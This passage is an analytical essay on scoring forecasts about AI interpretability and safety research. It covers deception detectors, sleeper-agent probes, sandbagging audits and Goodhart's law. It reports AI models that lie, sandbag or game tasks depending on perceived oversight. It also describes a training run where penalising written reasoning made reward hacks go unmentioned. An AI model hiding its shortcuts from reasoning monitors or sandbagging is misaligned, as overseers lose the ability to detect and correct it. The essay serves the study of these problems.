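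The distinction explains the DeepMind result well, since harmful intent is a known concept. It explains the results on discovery tasks less well. Semantic search was competitive with SAEs in the auditing game, ordinary probes could also find accidental patterns in datasets, and tools that needed no access to model internals did better on the 56 models. People also proposed the distinction after seeing many of the results. A fair test would be to register a forecast that SAEs will beat named baselines on a new set of discovery tasks.

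Work on known concepts has also made some progress. According to ScienceToStartup, Jørgensen and Hansen found in 2026 that SAE features can steer a language model's output about as well as LoRA, a widely used retraining method that takes little compute. But people had to label the concepts for the features, and one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they normally don't need labels. A similar result in a paper covered by Casper's predictions could have failed the test he set in May, which required beating methods like LoRA, but passed the one he set in October, which only required competing with them.

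The developers of the Qwen language models have published SAEs as development tools for steering models, analysing evaluations and improving training. These uses are practical, but better training can make a model more capable as well as safer. None of the predictions Casper scored measured net safety benefit, which he had put at the top of his five tiers.

### One method or the whole problem

A task can be tractable even if SAEs fail at it. In DeepMind's experiment, linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. A forecast that some method would do this reliably would therefore have resolved YES, even though a forecast that SAEs would be the best detector would have resolved NO. Smith and colleagues thought that companies could already use such probes for cheap monitoring.

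One method's failure may matter little if other methods could still solve the problem. Suppose four unrelated methods each have a 25% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. If one fails, that chance falls to 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. It should fall further if the methods share a weakness.

Marks and Nanda disagreed about what had failed. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data, so DeepMind's experiment tested an assumption about classifiers more than SAEs themselves. He thought that when a method that doesn't involve understanding the model wins, people should lower their estimate of how much they need interpretability in general. He counted most linear probes as such methods because they classify inputs without explaining anything. Nanda replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and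 that such a large gap suggested SAEs had failed to find the right concept. He added that he had changed his mind because of many disappointments, and that good uses shouldn't be so hard to find if SAEs worked well.

Their disagreement affects which forecasts the result should change. If Nanda is right, a forecaster should lower the forecast for SAEs and mostly keep the forecasts for other interpretability methods. If Marks is right, strong baselines make it harder for any interpretability method to show that it is useful, so a forecaster should lower every forecast that requires beating a baseline. But the practical problem may be easier than people thought, since a simpler method can solve it.

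Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases where nobody can collect the data to train a probe. For instance, it may be hard to find data that distinguishes a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what it expects people to believe. He had helped show that researchers could use SAE features to remove a gender bias from a classifier without labelled examples of gender. When someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, Marks became less confident that the method would succeed on harder cases. Shah doubted that the missing-data problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

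Newer tools are a reason not to give up on the wider problem. Anthropic's researchers have since built a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. Auditing agents with this tool were better at finding the root cause of a model's misalignment than agents using baseline methods, and could succeed without seeing the training data responsible. This is closer to what people hoped SAEs would do, but it would not count toward a forecast that named SAEs.

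Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in SAEs from a fixable one, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* acknowledges that a future form of SAE might be useful even if current ones aren't. Forecasters can deal with this by asking separately whether SAEs will beat a given baseline on a given task by a given date, and whether any method that uses the model's internals will do the same. A NO to the first question and a YES to the second would be evidence against SAEs but not against interpretability as a whole.

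## Open forecasts on detecting deception

Nobody can yet score the interpretability forecasts that matter most for safety. Two expectations from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI.

### Amodei's goal and Nanda's reply

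Amodei bases his forecast on the pace of recent work. Researchers had moved from finding single features to tracing circuits, which nobody could do a year before he wrote. Circuits are groups of features that show the steps by which a model reaches an answer. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, the model's feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, and one for Austin follows. He concedes that researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that a model probably contains millions. In the long run, he wants a check-up for models, like a brain scan, with a high chance of revealing problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He considers the work urgent because he thinks AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

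Nanda no longer sees interpretability as a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Current tools miss some concepts and misdescribe others, and researchers have no known correct answers to check them against. Even if a tool explained 99% of a model's activity, the deception could be in the other 1%. He is therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is deceptive than to show that it isn't. He thinks judging a model only by its outputs has equally deep problems, so he would combine several imperfect methods. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would still be incredibly helpful.

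The two positions are compatible as stated, because Amodei's goal is to detect most problems in the models of 2027, while Nanda's argument is about AI far more intelligent than people. Nanda tentatively suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as the standard for high reliability. A scan that found 70% of problems in 2027 would arguably meet Amodei's goal but fall far short of that standard. Headlines such as Gülen's (2025) *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* make the two positions seem more opposed than they are.

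Amodei and Nanda would need a stricter outcome and a later date for a judge to be able to score their disagreement. Amodei's separate five-to-ten-year bet on interpretability ends between April 2030 and April 2035. The question could be whether, by April 2035, blind auditors who rely on interpretability will find 99% of the flaws planted in the most capable models. Amodei's bet seems to imply a probability well above one half, while Nanda's argument seems to imply a low one. But Nanda says he can't predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research would achieve, so he might want a separate forecast for that case.

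As of early December 2026, Amodei's goal is due in a few weeks if "by 2027" means before the year begins, or in about a year if it means before the year ends. His essay doesn't list the model problems to be counted, so deciding whether "most" has been reached would be partly a matter of opinion. There are some signs of progress. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 showed unspoken awareness of being tested during its pre-release audit, which would be hard to detect from the model's words alone.

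Nanda's expectation looks sound so far, although nobody can yet test a claim about superintelligent systems. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes researchers giving up hope that a single technique would do everything. It adds that the field is starting to feel exciting again.

### A question about scheming

In February 2026 someone drafted a much more precise question. Will a leading Western laboratory publish an interpretability method that detects scheming with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on unseen scenarios by July 2027? Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while pretending to comply. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

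The question is the second of 36 in a document that begins with *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging by 2027?* The document's author and publisher are unclear. The question has no probability attached, so it serves as an example of wording but can't be scored as a forecast.

Much of the question's wording is careful. The question names five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and requires a test on a flagship model or one of similar size. It excludes methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, and the test scenarios must not have been in the detector's training data. The threshold is high but not unrealistic, since the background notes list 0.88 as the best AUROC on Anthropic's own honesty benchmark.

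The question's definition of scheming is flawed because it covers only behaviour that emerged from training without anyone asking for it, and few or no confirmed cases exist to test a detector on. The same document reports that the UK AI Security Institute reviewed more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no unprompted sandbagging. If confirmed cases remain this rare, the question will resolve NO however good detectors become.

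Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that enough natural cases turn up in time, a 25% chance that a detector then reaches 0.95 on them, and a 60% chance that a laboratory publishes the result in a form that counts. The probability of YES is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 3%. If detectors became perfect, the probability would rise only to 12%. A reader who saw the 3% forecast might conclude that experts had little faith in detectors, when most of the doubt was about whether enough natural cases would turn up.

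The question could also resolve YES too easily, because it sets no minimum number of cases. With one natural case and 20 honest transcripts, a detector that guessed at random would reach an AUROC of 0.95 about one time in ten. Even with ten natural cases and plenty of honest ones, a measured AUROC of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.05, by a standard approximation, so the true figure could easily be below 0.90.

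A judge also might not exclude planted cases. The definition contrasts behaviour that arises from training with behaviour that a user's prompt requests, and researchers plant secret goals through training. In the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran, the model did things that its training had never rewarded. Judges could disagree about whether that behaviour was emergent or planted, and so resolve the question differently on the same paper.

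### When most alarms are false

A detector could pass the 0.95 AUROC threshold and still be almost useless for monitoring. Suppose it catches 90% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.965. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, then out of 100,000 replies the detector catches 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and flags 9,990 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 10,080 flags, or about 0.9%, are correct.

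Developers can make the same detector stricter by raising the score at which it sounds an alarm, but it then misses more deception.

| Honest replies flagged | Deceptive replies caught | Correct alarms per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90 of 10,080 (0.9%) |
| 1% | 59% | 59 of 1,058 (5.6%) |
| 0.1% | 30% | 30 of 130 (23%) |

The AUROC is the same in all three rows, and it does not depend on how common deception is. If half the models an auditor examined were deceptive, 90% of the alarms at the first setting would be correct.

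Combining detectors helps a great deal if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a second check, also with a 90% catch rate and 10% false alarms, examines everything the first one flags. The two together would catch 81 of the 100 deceptive replies and flag 999 honest ones, so 7.5% of the alarms would be correct. A third such check would raise that to 42%, but if all three made the same mistakes, the second and third would add nothing. The benefit of combining checks with unrelated mistakes underlies Nanda's preference for several imperfect safeguards and explains why he values interpretability even if it is no more accurate than other methods.

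### How well detectors do

Detectors do best on deception that researchers planted in a simple way. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, from 2024, tested models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers built a probe from a single pair of examples, in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The probe separated prompts that set off the bad behaviour from safe ones with an AUROC above 0.99. Anthropic cautioned that the signal might be a by-product of how the researchers planted the behaviour.

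A broader test came from the UK AI Security Institute in June 2026. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) first prompted 31 openly available models either to lie or to be honest about trivia. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly when nothing encouraged it to lie, so a wrong answer was probably not just ignorance.

They then trained 13 models to hide something. One, for example, assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The team discarded these models' responses if the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also checked some of the models on unfamiliar tasks. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% or 78% of these tasks on average, depending on the base model.

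The median results for three of the detectors follow. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe: reads internal activity during the reply | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
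| Did-You-Lie probe: reads internal activity as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions: uses the probabilities of yes and no on 50 other questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Apollo probe shows why AUROC alone can mislead. It ranked a trained lie above an honest reply 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. The team had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, which worked poorly on the trained models. Someone using the probe would have to choose a threshold without knowing what the lies looked like.

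The probes also seem to fail for different reasons. The Apollo probe still did badly when the team prompted ordinary models to hide the user's gender instead of training them to, so it may not detect this style of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on the prompted models, which suggests that training made the lie harder for it to detect.

The fourth detector was a language model that read the subject's written reasoning and its reply. It did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The study's design favoured it, because the team had used the same written reasoning to verify that the models were hiding something. It wouldn't count under the February 2026 question, which requires a method that examines the model's internals. Developers can also lose this kind of evidence by penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

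Cooney and colleagues found that all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, so lies may become easier to detect as models improve. But they tested only prompted lies, and they didn't train any model to evade the detectors, which a real schemer might learn to do. They conclude that lie detectors could plausibly contribute to a wider audit, but are far from supporting confident claims about what a model believes.

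Earlier results also need some discounting. The original paper on the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the alarm threshold differently from the paper's method. After they corrected this, the share caught in the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. A forecast based on the original figure could have resolved YES a year before anyone noticed the discrepancy.

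Probes do even worse on deception unlike anything in their training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes on such cases and found AUROCs between 0.571 and 0.722. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probes caught between 1.8% and 7.5% of the deception. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, fewer than 1% of even the best probe's alarms would be correct. These are probably the most useful numbers available to a forecaster, because the tests behind them come closest to how a company would use a detector on an unfamiliar model.

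### Deciding what counts as deception

Testing a deception detector requires correctly labelled examples, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that getting them is the main obstacle to progress. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A bluffing poker player does this, but an opossum playing dead is following an instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum.

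A second difficulty is that role-play can look like deception. In one honesty benchmark, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but included stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. The benchmark counts this as dishonest, though the model may have been writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

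A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and had great difficulty getting Gemini to admit otherwise. They think Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, in which case its answers weren't lies.

Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by training models to deceive, but then they have to show that the model knows it is deceiving. The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging audit of December 2025 has this weakness. The auditors classified at most two of five models correctly. The sandbagging models imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and according to the audit's paper, these models probably don't think of themselves as sandbagging. A detector that looks for intent could therefore miss them and still work on a model that is really scheming, so the audit is weaker evidence against such detectors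 than the auditors' low score would suggest.

Asking the models doesn't settle whether they are sandbagging either. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, the model the institute had used to build its sandbaggers, 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The model had no sandbagging training, but three of its answers falsely indicated that it was sandbagging.

Testing lie detectors is also circular. To label a statement as a lie, researchers must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore build test cases only from lies they can already expose, and the lies that matter most may be ones that nobody can expose. Using a model's written reasoning as proof has the same limitation, because researchers can then label only the lies that the model put into words.

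Natural cases would avoid some of these problems, but they are hard to label and may not exist yet. Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that current models never deceive strategically in natural settings. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues still listed the lack of real examples as a central challenge.

The sandbagging audit showed that training on correct answers can restore a model's full performance without anyone detecting deception. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the research organisation FAR.AI doubts that this will work for tests of a model's values. A mathematics problem has a correct answer to train on, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a test of whether a model would betray its developer.

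### The question redrafted

A better version would cover planted and natural cases separately. The numbers below are illustrative, and the outcome clause follows the earlier checklist.

| | Planted cases | Natural cases |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | Three kinds of trained lie that are absent from the detector's training data, each with 200 lies and 2,000 honest replies | At least 30 confirmed cases from at least three developers' models by 30 June 2028, with 2,000 honest replies |
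| Labels | The team that trained the models shows that they act on the beliefs they deny, in unfamiliar tasks | Two investigators who haven't seen any detector's scores agree that the model meant to deceive |
| Success | The detector uses internal activity and catches at least 80% of each kind, with at most 1% false alarms | The same detector, with the same alarm threshold, catches at least 80% with at most 1% false alarms |
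| Baseline | It catches at least 5 percentage points more than a language model that reads the reasoning and reply, at the same false-alarm rate | None, but the judges publish the comparison |
| Effort | By 31 March 2027, funders irrevocably commit $20 million for researchers and $10 million for computing power to work on deception detectors | The same |
| Void if | The money isn't committed | The money isn't committed, or fewer than 30 cases turn up |
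| Date | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2028 |

Three named judges, none of whom works for an AI developer or a team that builds detectors, would rule on both questions by 31 March 2029. Any team could submit a detector, including one at a university or government institute. The judges should read a sample of the transcripts themselves. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes two errors in tests for scheming that the researchers found only by doing so.

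A third, unconditional question would be whether investigators will confirm 30 natural cases of scheming by 30 June 2028. This would separate doubts about whether natural scheming will turn up from doubts about the detectors, which the original question combined.

The success clause replaces AUROC with a catch rate at a fixed rate of false alarms, because that is what a company would experience. With one deceptive reply in 1,000, about 7% of the alarms would be correct, so investigators would check 13 or 14 alarms for each real case, which is tedious but possible. The 2,000 honest replies are necessary because a small set can't measure a 1% false-alarm rate. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* leaves that figure blank wherever a test set has fewer than 100 negative cases.

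Testing a deception detector on kinds of lie it wasn't trained on is stricter than testing it on new examples of a familiar kind. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on models instructed to deceive, then tests the probes on three other types of lie. Not every model in the study had data for all three types, so a forecast should also name the models in advance.

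In natural cases, the best evidence of intent would be an action that contradicts what the model says. Smith and colleagues also suggest changing one detail of the situation at a time. If a model hides a mistake only when it has reason to think the user will believe it, the behavior is less likely to be a reflex.

The 2026 evidence supports a fairly low probability for the planted question, perhaps 20%, because the best probe would have to catch more than ten times as much unfamiliar deception as it does now. But Cooney and colleagues name two promising approaches, training detectors on many kinds of models trained to lie and reading more than one layer of a model's activity, so the forecast should allow some chance of a large improvement.

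The question about naturally occurring deception is harder to interpret, even if it resolves YES. Investigators can confirm only the cases they notice, which will tend to be the clumsiest. A detector that catches 80% of those cases may catch a far smaller share of the lies nobody has found.

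## How resolution criteria and measures get gamed

People may find ways to satisfy the wording of even a carefully drafted question, such as the one on planted lies, without solving the problem. Researchers can optimise for the measure, forecasters can influence or foresee the result, and the AI system can change what the test measures. These problems differ from honest ambiguity, where a judge can't tell what the wording means.

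### Satisfying the wording

Rethink Priorities describes a betting market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The count was his account's total at the end of the week minus its total at the start, so deleting old tweets lowered it. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars during a live stream and offered more if he deleted a lot of tweets, which he did. Several people made over $10,000, and at least one lost $15,000.

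A question's wording can also defeat its purpose when nobody cheats. Traders in another market bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched one, but the department wouldn't comment on intelligence matters, so the market resolved NO.

A safety forecast might resolve as true if fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed against a leading model. A developer could meet that criterion with a model that refuses every request. To close the loophole, the criterion could also require the model to answer 95% of harmless requests.

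Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends "pre-gaming" a measure, which means looking for such loopholes before adopting it. A forecaster could pay outsiders for each way they find to satisfy a draft clause without solving the problem. Manheim warns that adding conditions can dictate the method. For example, if the jailbreak clause required the model itself to refuse, it would exclude a separate filter that worked just as well.

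The alternative is to let the judge follow the question's intent. *Systematizing epistemics* compares the choice to one in accounting. Under detailed rules, accountants exploit each gap until someone writes a new rule. Broad principles are harder to exploit, but it is also harder to predict how an official will apply them. The essay's author suggests in the comments that intent should decide ambiguous cases but never override clear wording. A reader replied that wording can be clear to one person and unclear to another. The author's rule still seems right for scored forecasts, because forecasters gave probabilities for the question as written.

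### Optimising the measure

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" for any case in which optimising a measure stops it from tracking the intended goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

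Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with any imperfect measure. A score reflects the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score tends to select for lucky errors too. Suppose a team trains 50 versions of an image classifier. Their true robust accuracy averages 65% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the benchmark adds random error of the same size. The best measured score will average about 68.2%, but the true accuracy of the version that got it will average only about 66.6%. A clause requiring 68% would more likely than not resolve YES, probably on a classifier whose true accuracy is below 68%. Retesting the winner on fresh photographs fixes this, because the new score won't include the same lucky error.

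In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the usual range fails at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may have the same problem above about 90%, because people can't classify many of the altered photographs that models still get wrong. The remedy is to set the threshold within the range where someone has checked that the measure works.

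Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both longer and better, but selecting for length alone produces long answers that are no better. Similarly, if an honesty benchmark gives credit for admitting uncertainty, a developer could raise a model's score by training it to add "I'm not sure" to everything, without making it more honest. Researchers should write down why the score ought to reflect honesty before they adopt such a benchmark, then confirm any gain on a test that the training couldn't affect so directly.

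In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. The standard example is a story, perhaps untrue, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if a funder paid laboratories for each planted flaw they found in their own models, the laboratories would have an incentive to plant easy ones. Having an outside organisation plant the flaws would remove that incentive.

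*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional error doesn't feel like what the original law was about. That may be right historically. A judge still needs to distinguish regressional from adversarial error, because fresh test items correct for a lucky score but not for a laboratory that chose easy flaws.

The harm from optimising a measure depends on how far the measure can diverge from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the distribution of these gaps determines whether pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal or harmful to it. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. Someone working out in advance how a safety benchmark could be gamed should therefore worry more about one trick that earns full marks than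 about ten tricks worth a point each.

### Forecasters who influence or foresee the result

The people who know most about a safety problem often do the research that will settle forecasts about it, and they choose which tasks to try and when to publish. When Neel Nanda opened his market on whether sparse autoencoders would beat baselines, Casper inferred that Nanda and his collaborators were already working on the question. There is no sign that the market influenced their research, and their published results were negative.

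Researchers can greatly improve their scores by choosing when to publish. Suppose a researcher forecasts a 20% chance of a breakthrough by 31 December and makes it in mid-December. Publishing on 31 December would give a Brier score of 0.64, while waiting one more day would lower it to 0.04. A judge could use the experiment's date instead of the publication date, but would need access to the laboratory's records.

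Forecasts can also influence the people who read them. Casper wrote that he had made his October 2024 predictions "ignoring the possibility of them being self-fulfilling". Researchers at the three companies could have treated his list as suggestions, and at least one of them, Rohin Shah, replied to it. Ignoring this possibility was reasonable for a blog post, but when forecasts can be self-fulfilling, an honest forecast may no longer get the best expected score.

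Suppose that publishing a probability q encourages researchers, so that the chance of success becomes 0.1 + 0.5q. The only honest forecast is then 20%, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The expected Brier score is:

(0.1 + 0.5q)(1 − q)² + (0.9 − 0.5q)q² = 0.1 + 0.3q

Suppose a safety project has a 20% chance of success if a forecaster publishes that figure, but only a 10% chance if the forecaster publishes 0%, because funders then withdraw support. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the expected score is 0.16 for the honest forecast and 0.10 for the forecast of 0%. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore publish 0%, even though this halves the project's chance of success. Keeping the forecast secret until the deadline would prevent this, but then funders couldn't use it.

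Some forecasters learn a result early, and commenters on Steinhardt's 2023 review of the MATH and MMLU forecasts disagreed about whether they should still take part. One forecaster had entered both the Hypermind contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament but skipped the MMLU question, among others, after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public. A reader replied that prediction markets encourage insider trading and that more accurate predictions would have been better. Another strongly disagreed, arguing that OpenAI's employees and early testers have a duty to keep its secrets and that a bet can reveal them. This reader thought insider trading wrongs whoever shared the secret rather than the market.

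An insider's forecast of a result they have already seen is not evidence that they can predict the next one. If several experts had known GPT-4's score and still submitted forecasts, experts as a group would have seemed better at forecasting than they were. Forecasters should declare any private information they have, and scorers should report insiders' results separately.

Closing the question early also helps. A reader of *Systematizing epistemics* pointed out that predictions made just before an event mostly restate news that is already widely known. For a research question, the ideal closing date is before the decisive experiments begin, though the forecasts then can't reflect anything learned later.

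### Models that change what the test measures

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

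| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

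If someone had forecast that open discussion of shortcuts would fall by at least half, the forecast would have resolved YES. A reader would have taken that result as a safety success, even though the model was hacking more.

By a rough estimate from Google's figures, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, assuming that the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks. Hacks that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Those it did mention fell only about 10%, from about 89 to 80, although the visible measure fell by 61%.

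Training favoured silent hacks because only hacks that the model discussed risked the penalty. This could happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Other kinds of training pressure can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a penalty, unrelated to hacking, for drifting too far from the original model. The model still learned to hack, while its reasoning read as if it were solving the problem. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

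A model may also behave differently depending on who it thinks is watching. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earns points. A test that mentions a strict grader might therefore record little gaming without showing how the model behaves unsupervised. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not consider adversarial behaviour by models because the ones it studied were too weak for it, but it warned that this could change.

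For forecasts about hacking, the judge should examine the model's solutions, because the model can stop mentioning a shortcut while still using it. A forecast whose outcome clause must rely on the model's written reasoning should be void if the developer has trained against that reasoning. The judge would need the training records to check this, and the Google case suggests that even the developer can be wrong about whether it happened.

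### When a measure fails before the date

Training a model on a test's answers can also spoil the test, a problem researchers call contamination. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID number.

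The benchmark had faulty tests too. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark). Most of these flaws were tests that rejected correct solutions. If no model could pass the flawed problems without cheating, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. The forecasters looked too optimistic about programming, but part of their error was overestimating how reliable the tests were.

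Contamination raised scores while the faulty tests lowered them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

The replacement failed as well. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. Even by the lower of its two counts of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so any model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones.

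A forecast about 2029 that relied on SWE-bench Verified would have lost its measure almost four years early. The same could happen to a forecast based on an honesty test whose questions and answers are public. The judge would have several options, none of them very good:

- Use the last published score. *Systematizing epistemics* gives this as an example of a rule that removes ambiguity and makes the question worse. Here it would turn a forecast about 2029 into one about February 2026.
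- Keep running the old test. This follows the wording, but the score increasingly reflects what the models have memorised.
- Switch to the successor that experts recommend. In this case the judge would have had to switch twice, and 80% on one benchmark doesn't mean the same as 80% on another.
- Void the forecast. This is honest about the single case but can bias the record.

Voiding forecasts whose benchmarks have been abandoned biases the scoring, because people tend to abandon a benchmark after its scores have risen. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 50% to each of 20 questions, and ten are on course to resolve YES. If five of those ten are voided because their benchmarks were abandoned, the remaining 15 questions contain five YES resolutions instead of the expected 7.5. The forecaster will look too optimistic even though the probabilities were right.

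The best protection is probably a sealed reserve of extra items, which the people who build the test would write at the start, by the same method, and keep unpublished. If the public items fail, the judge uses the reserve, and the original threshold still makes sense. With 200 items in reserve, a score near 80% would have a standard error of 2.8 points, which is tolerable unless the result is close to the threshold. A reserve wouldn't help if the test-writing method were at fault, as with many of the flaws OpenAI found, so somebody should audit a sample of items before the forecast opens. The clause should also specify who can declare a measure unusable, and it should exclude any developer whose models are doing badly on it.

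### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Clarity | Money | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test set | Forecasters can't inspect what they are forecasting | High: new items for each use | Test writers must stay out of the research |
| Several measures | Needs a rule for mixed results | Rises with each measure | Each measure needs someone who knows its loopholes |
| Named judges | Forecasters must guess how judges will rule | Days of paid work for each question | Qualified people often have a stake |
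| Rule for replacing a measure | Makes the question longer | Moderate, if it includes a reserve | Someone must recognise when a measure has failed |
| Separating forecasters from researchers | None | Low | Loses the people who know the most |

Keeping a measure secret works less well over time. Manheim notes that people infer a hidden measure from who gets rewarded, so it works best when used once and then changed. Testing a company's model also usually means sending the questions to the company's own servers. The organisers could reassure forecasters by publishing a few sample items and depositing the full set with a third party before anyone gives a probability. OpenAI calls privately written tasks with trained graders "resource-intensive", and few safety projects have its budget.

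Using several measures would have exposed the problem in Google's run, where the solutions contradicted the reasoning. It is harder to decide how many measures a solution must pass. Suppose a real solution has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent measures, and a false one has a 30% chance. Requiring a solution to pass all three would cut the chance of a false YES to 2.7%, but a real solution would pass only 51% of the time. If it had to pass at least two, a real solution would succeed 90% of the time and a false one 22% of the time. The measures also have to fail for different reasons because, as Manheim points out, testing students in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on every test.

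Manheim also suggests leaving part of a measure to chance. Organisers could register five test sets and draw one at random after the deadline. Forecasters would still have a definite question, but a team that wanted to game the measure would have to prepare for all five sets. The drawback is that organisers would have to pay for five sets and use only one.

Public forecasting sites have limited staff time for judging questions. According to *Question writing*, Metaculus rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they seem important enough. Reading transcripts to decide whether a model meant to deceive would take far longer. Safety questions of this kind need their own paid judges, with funding that is secure until the deadline.

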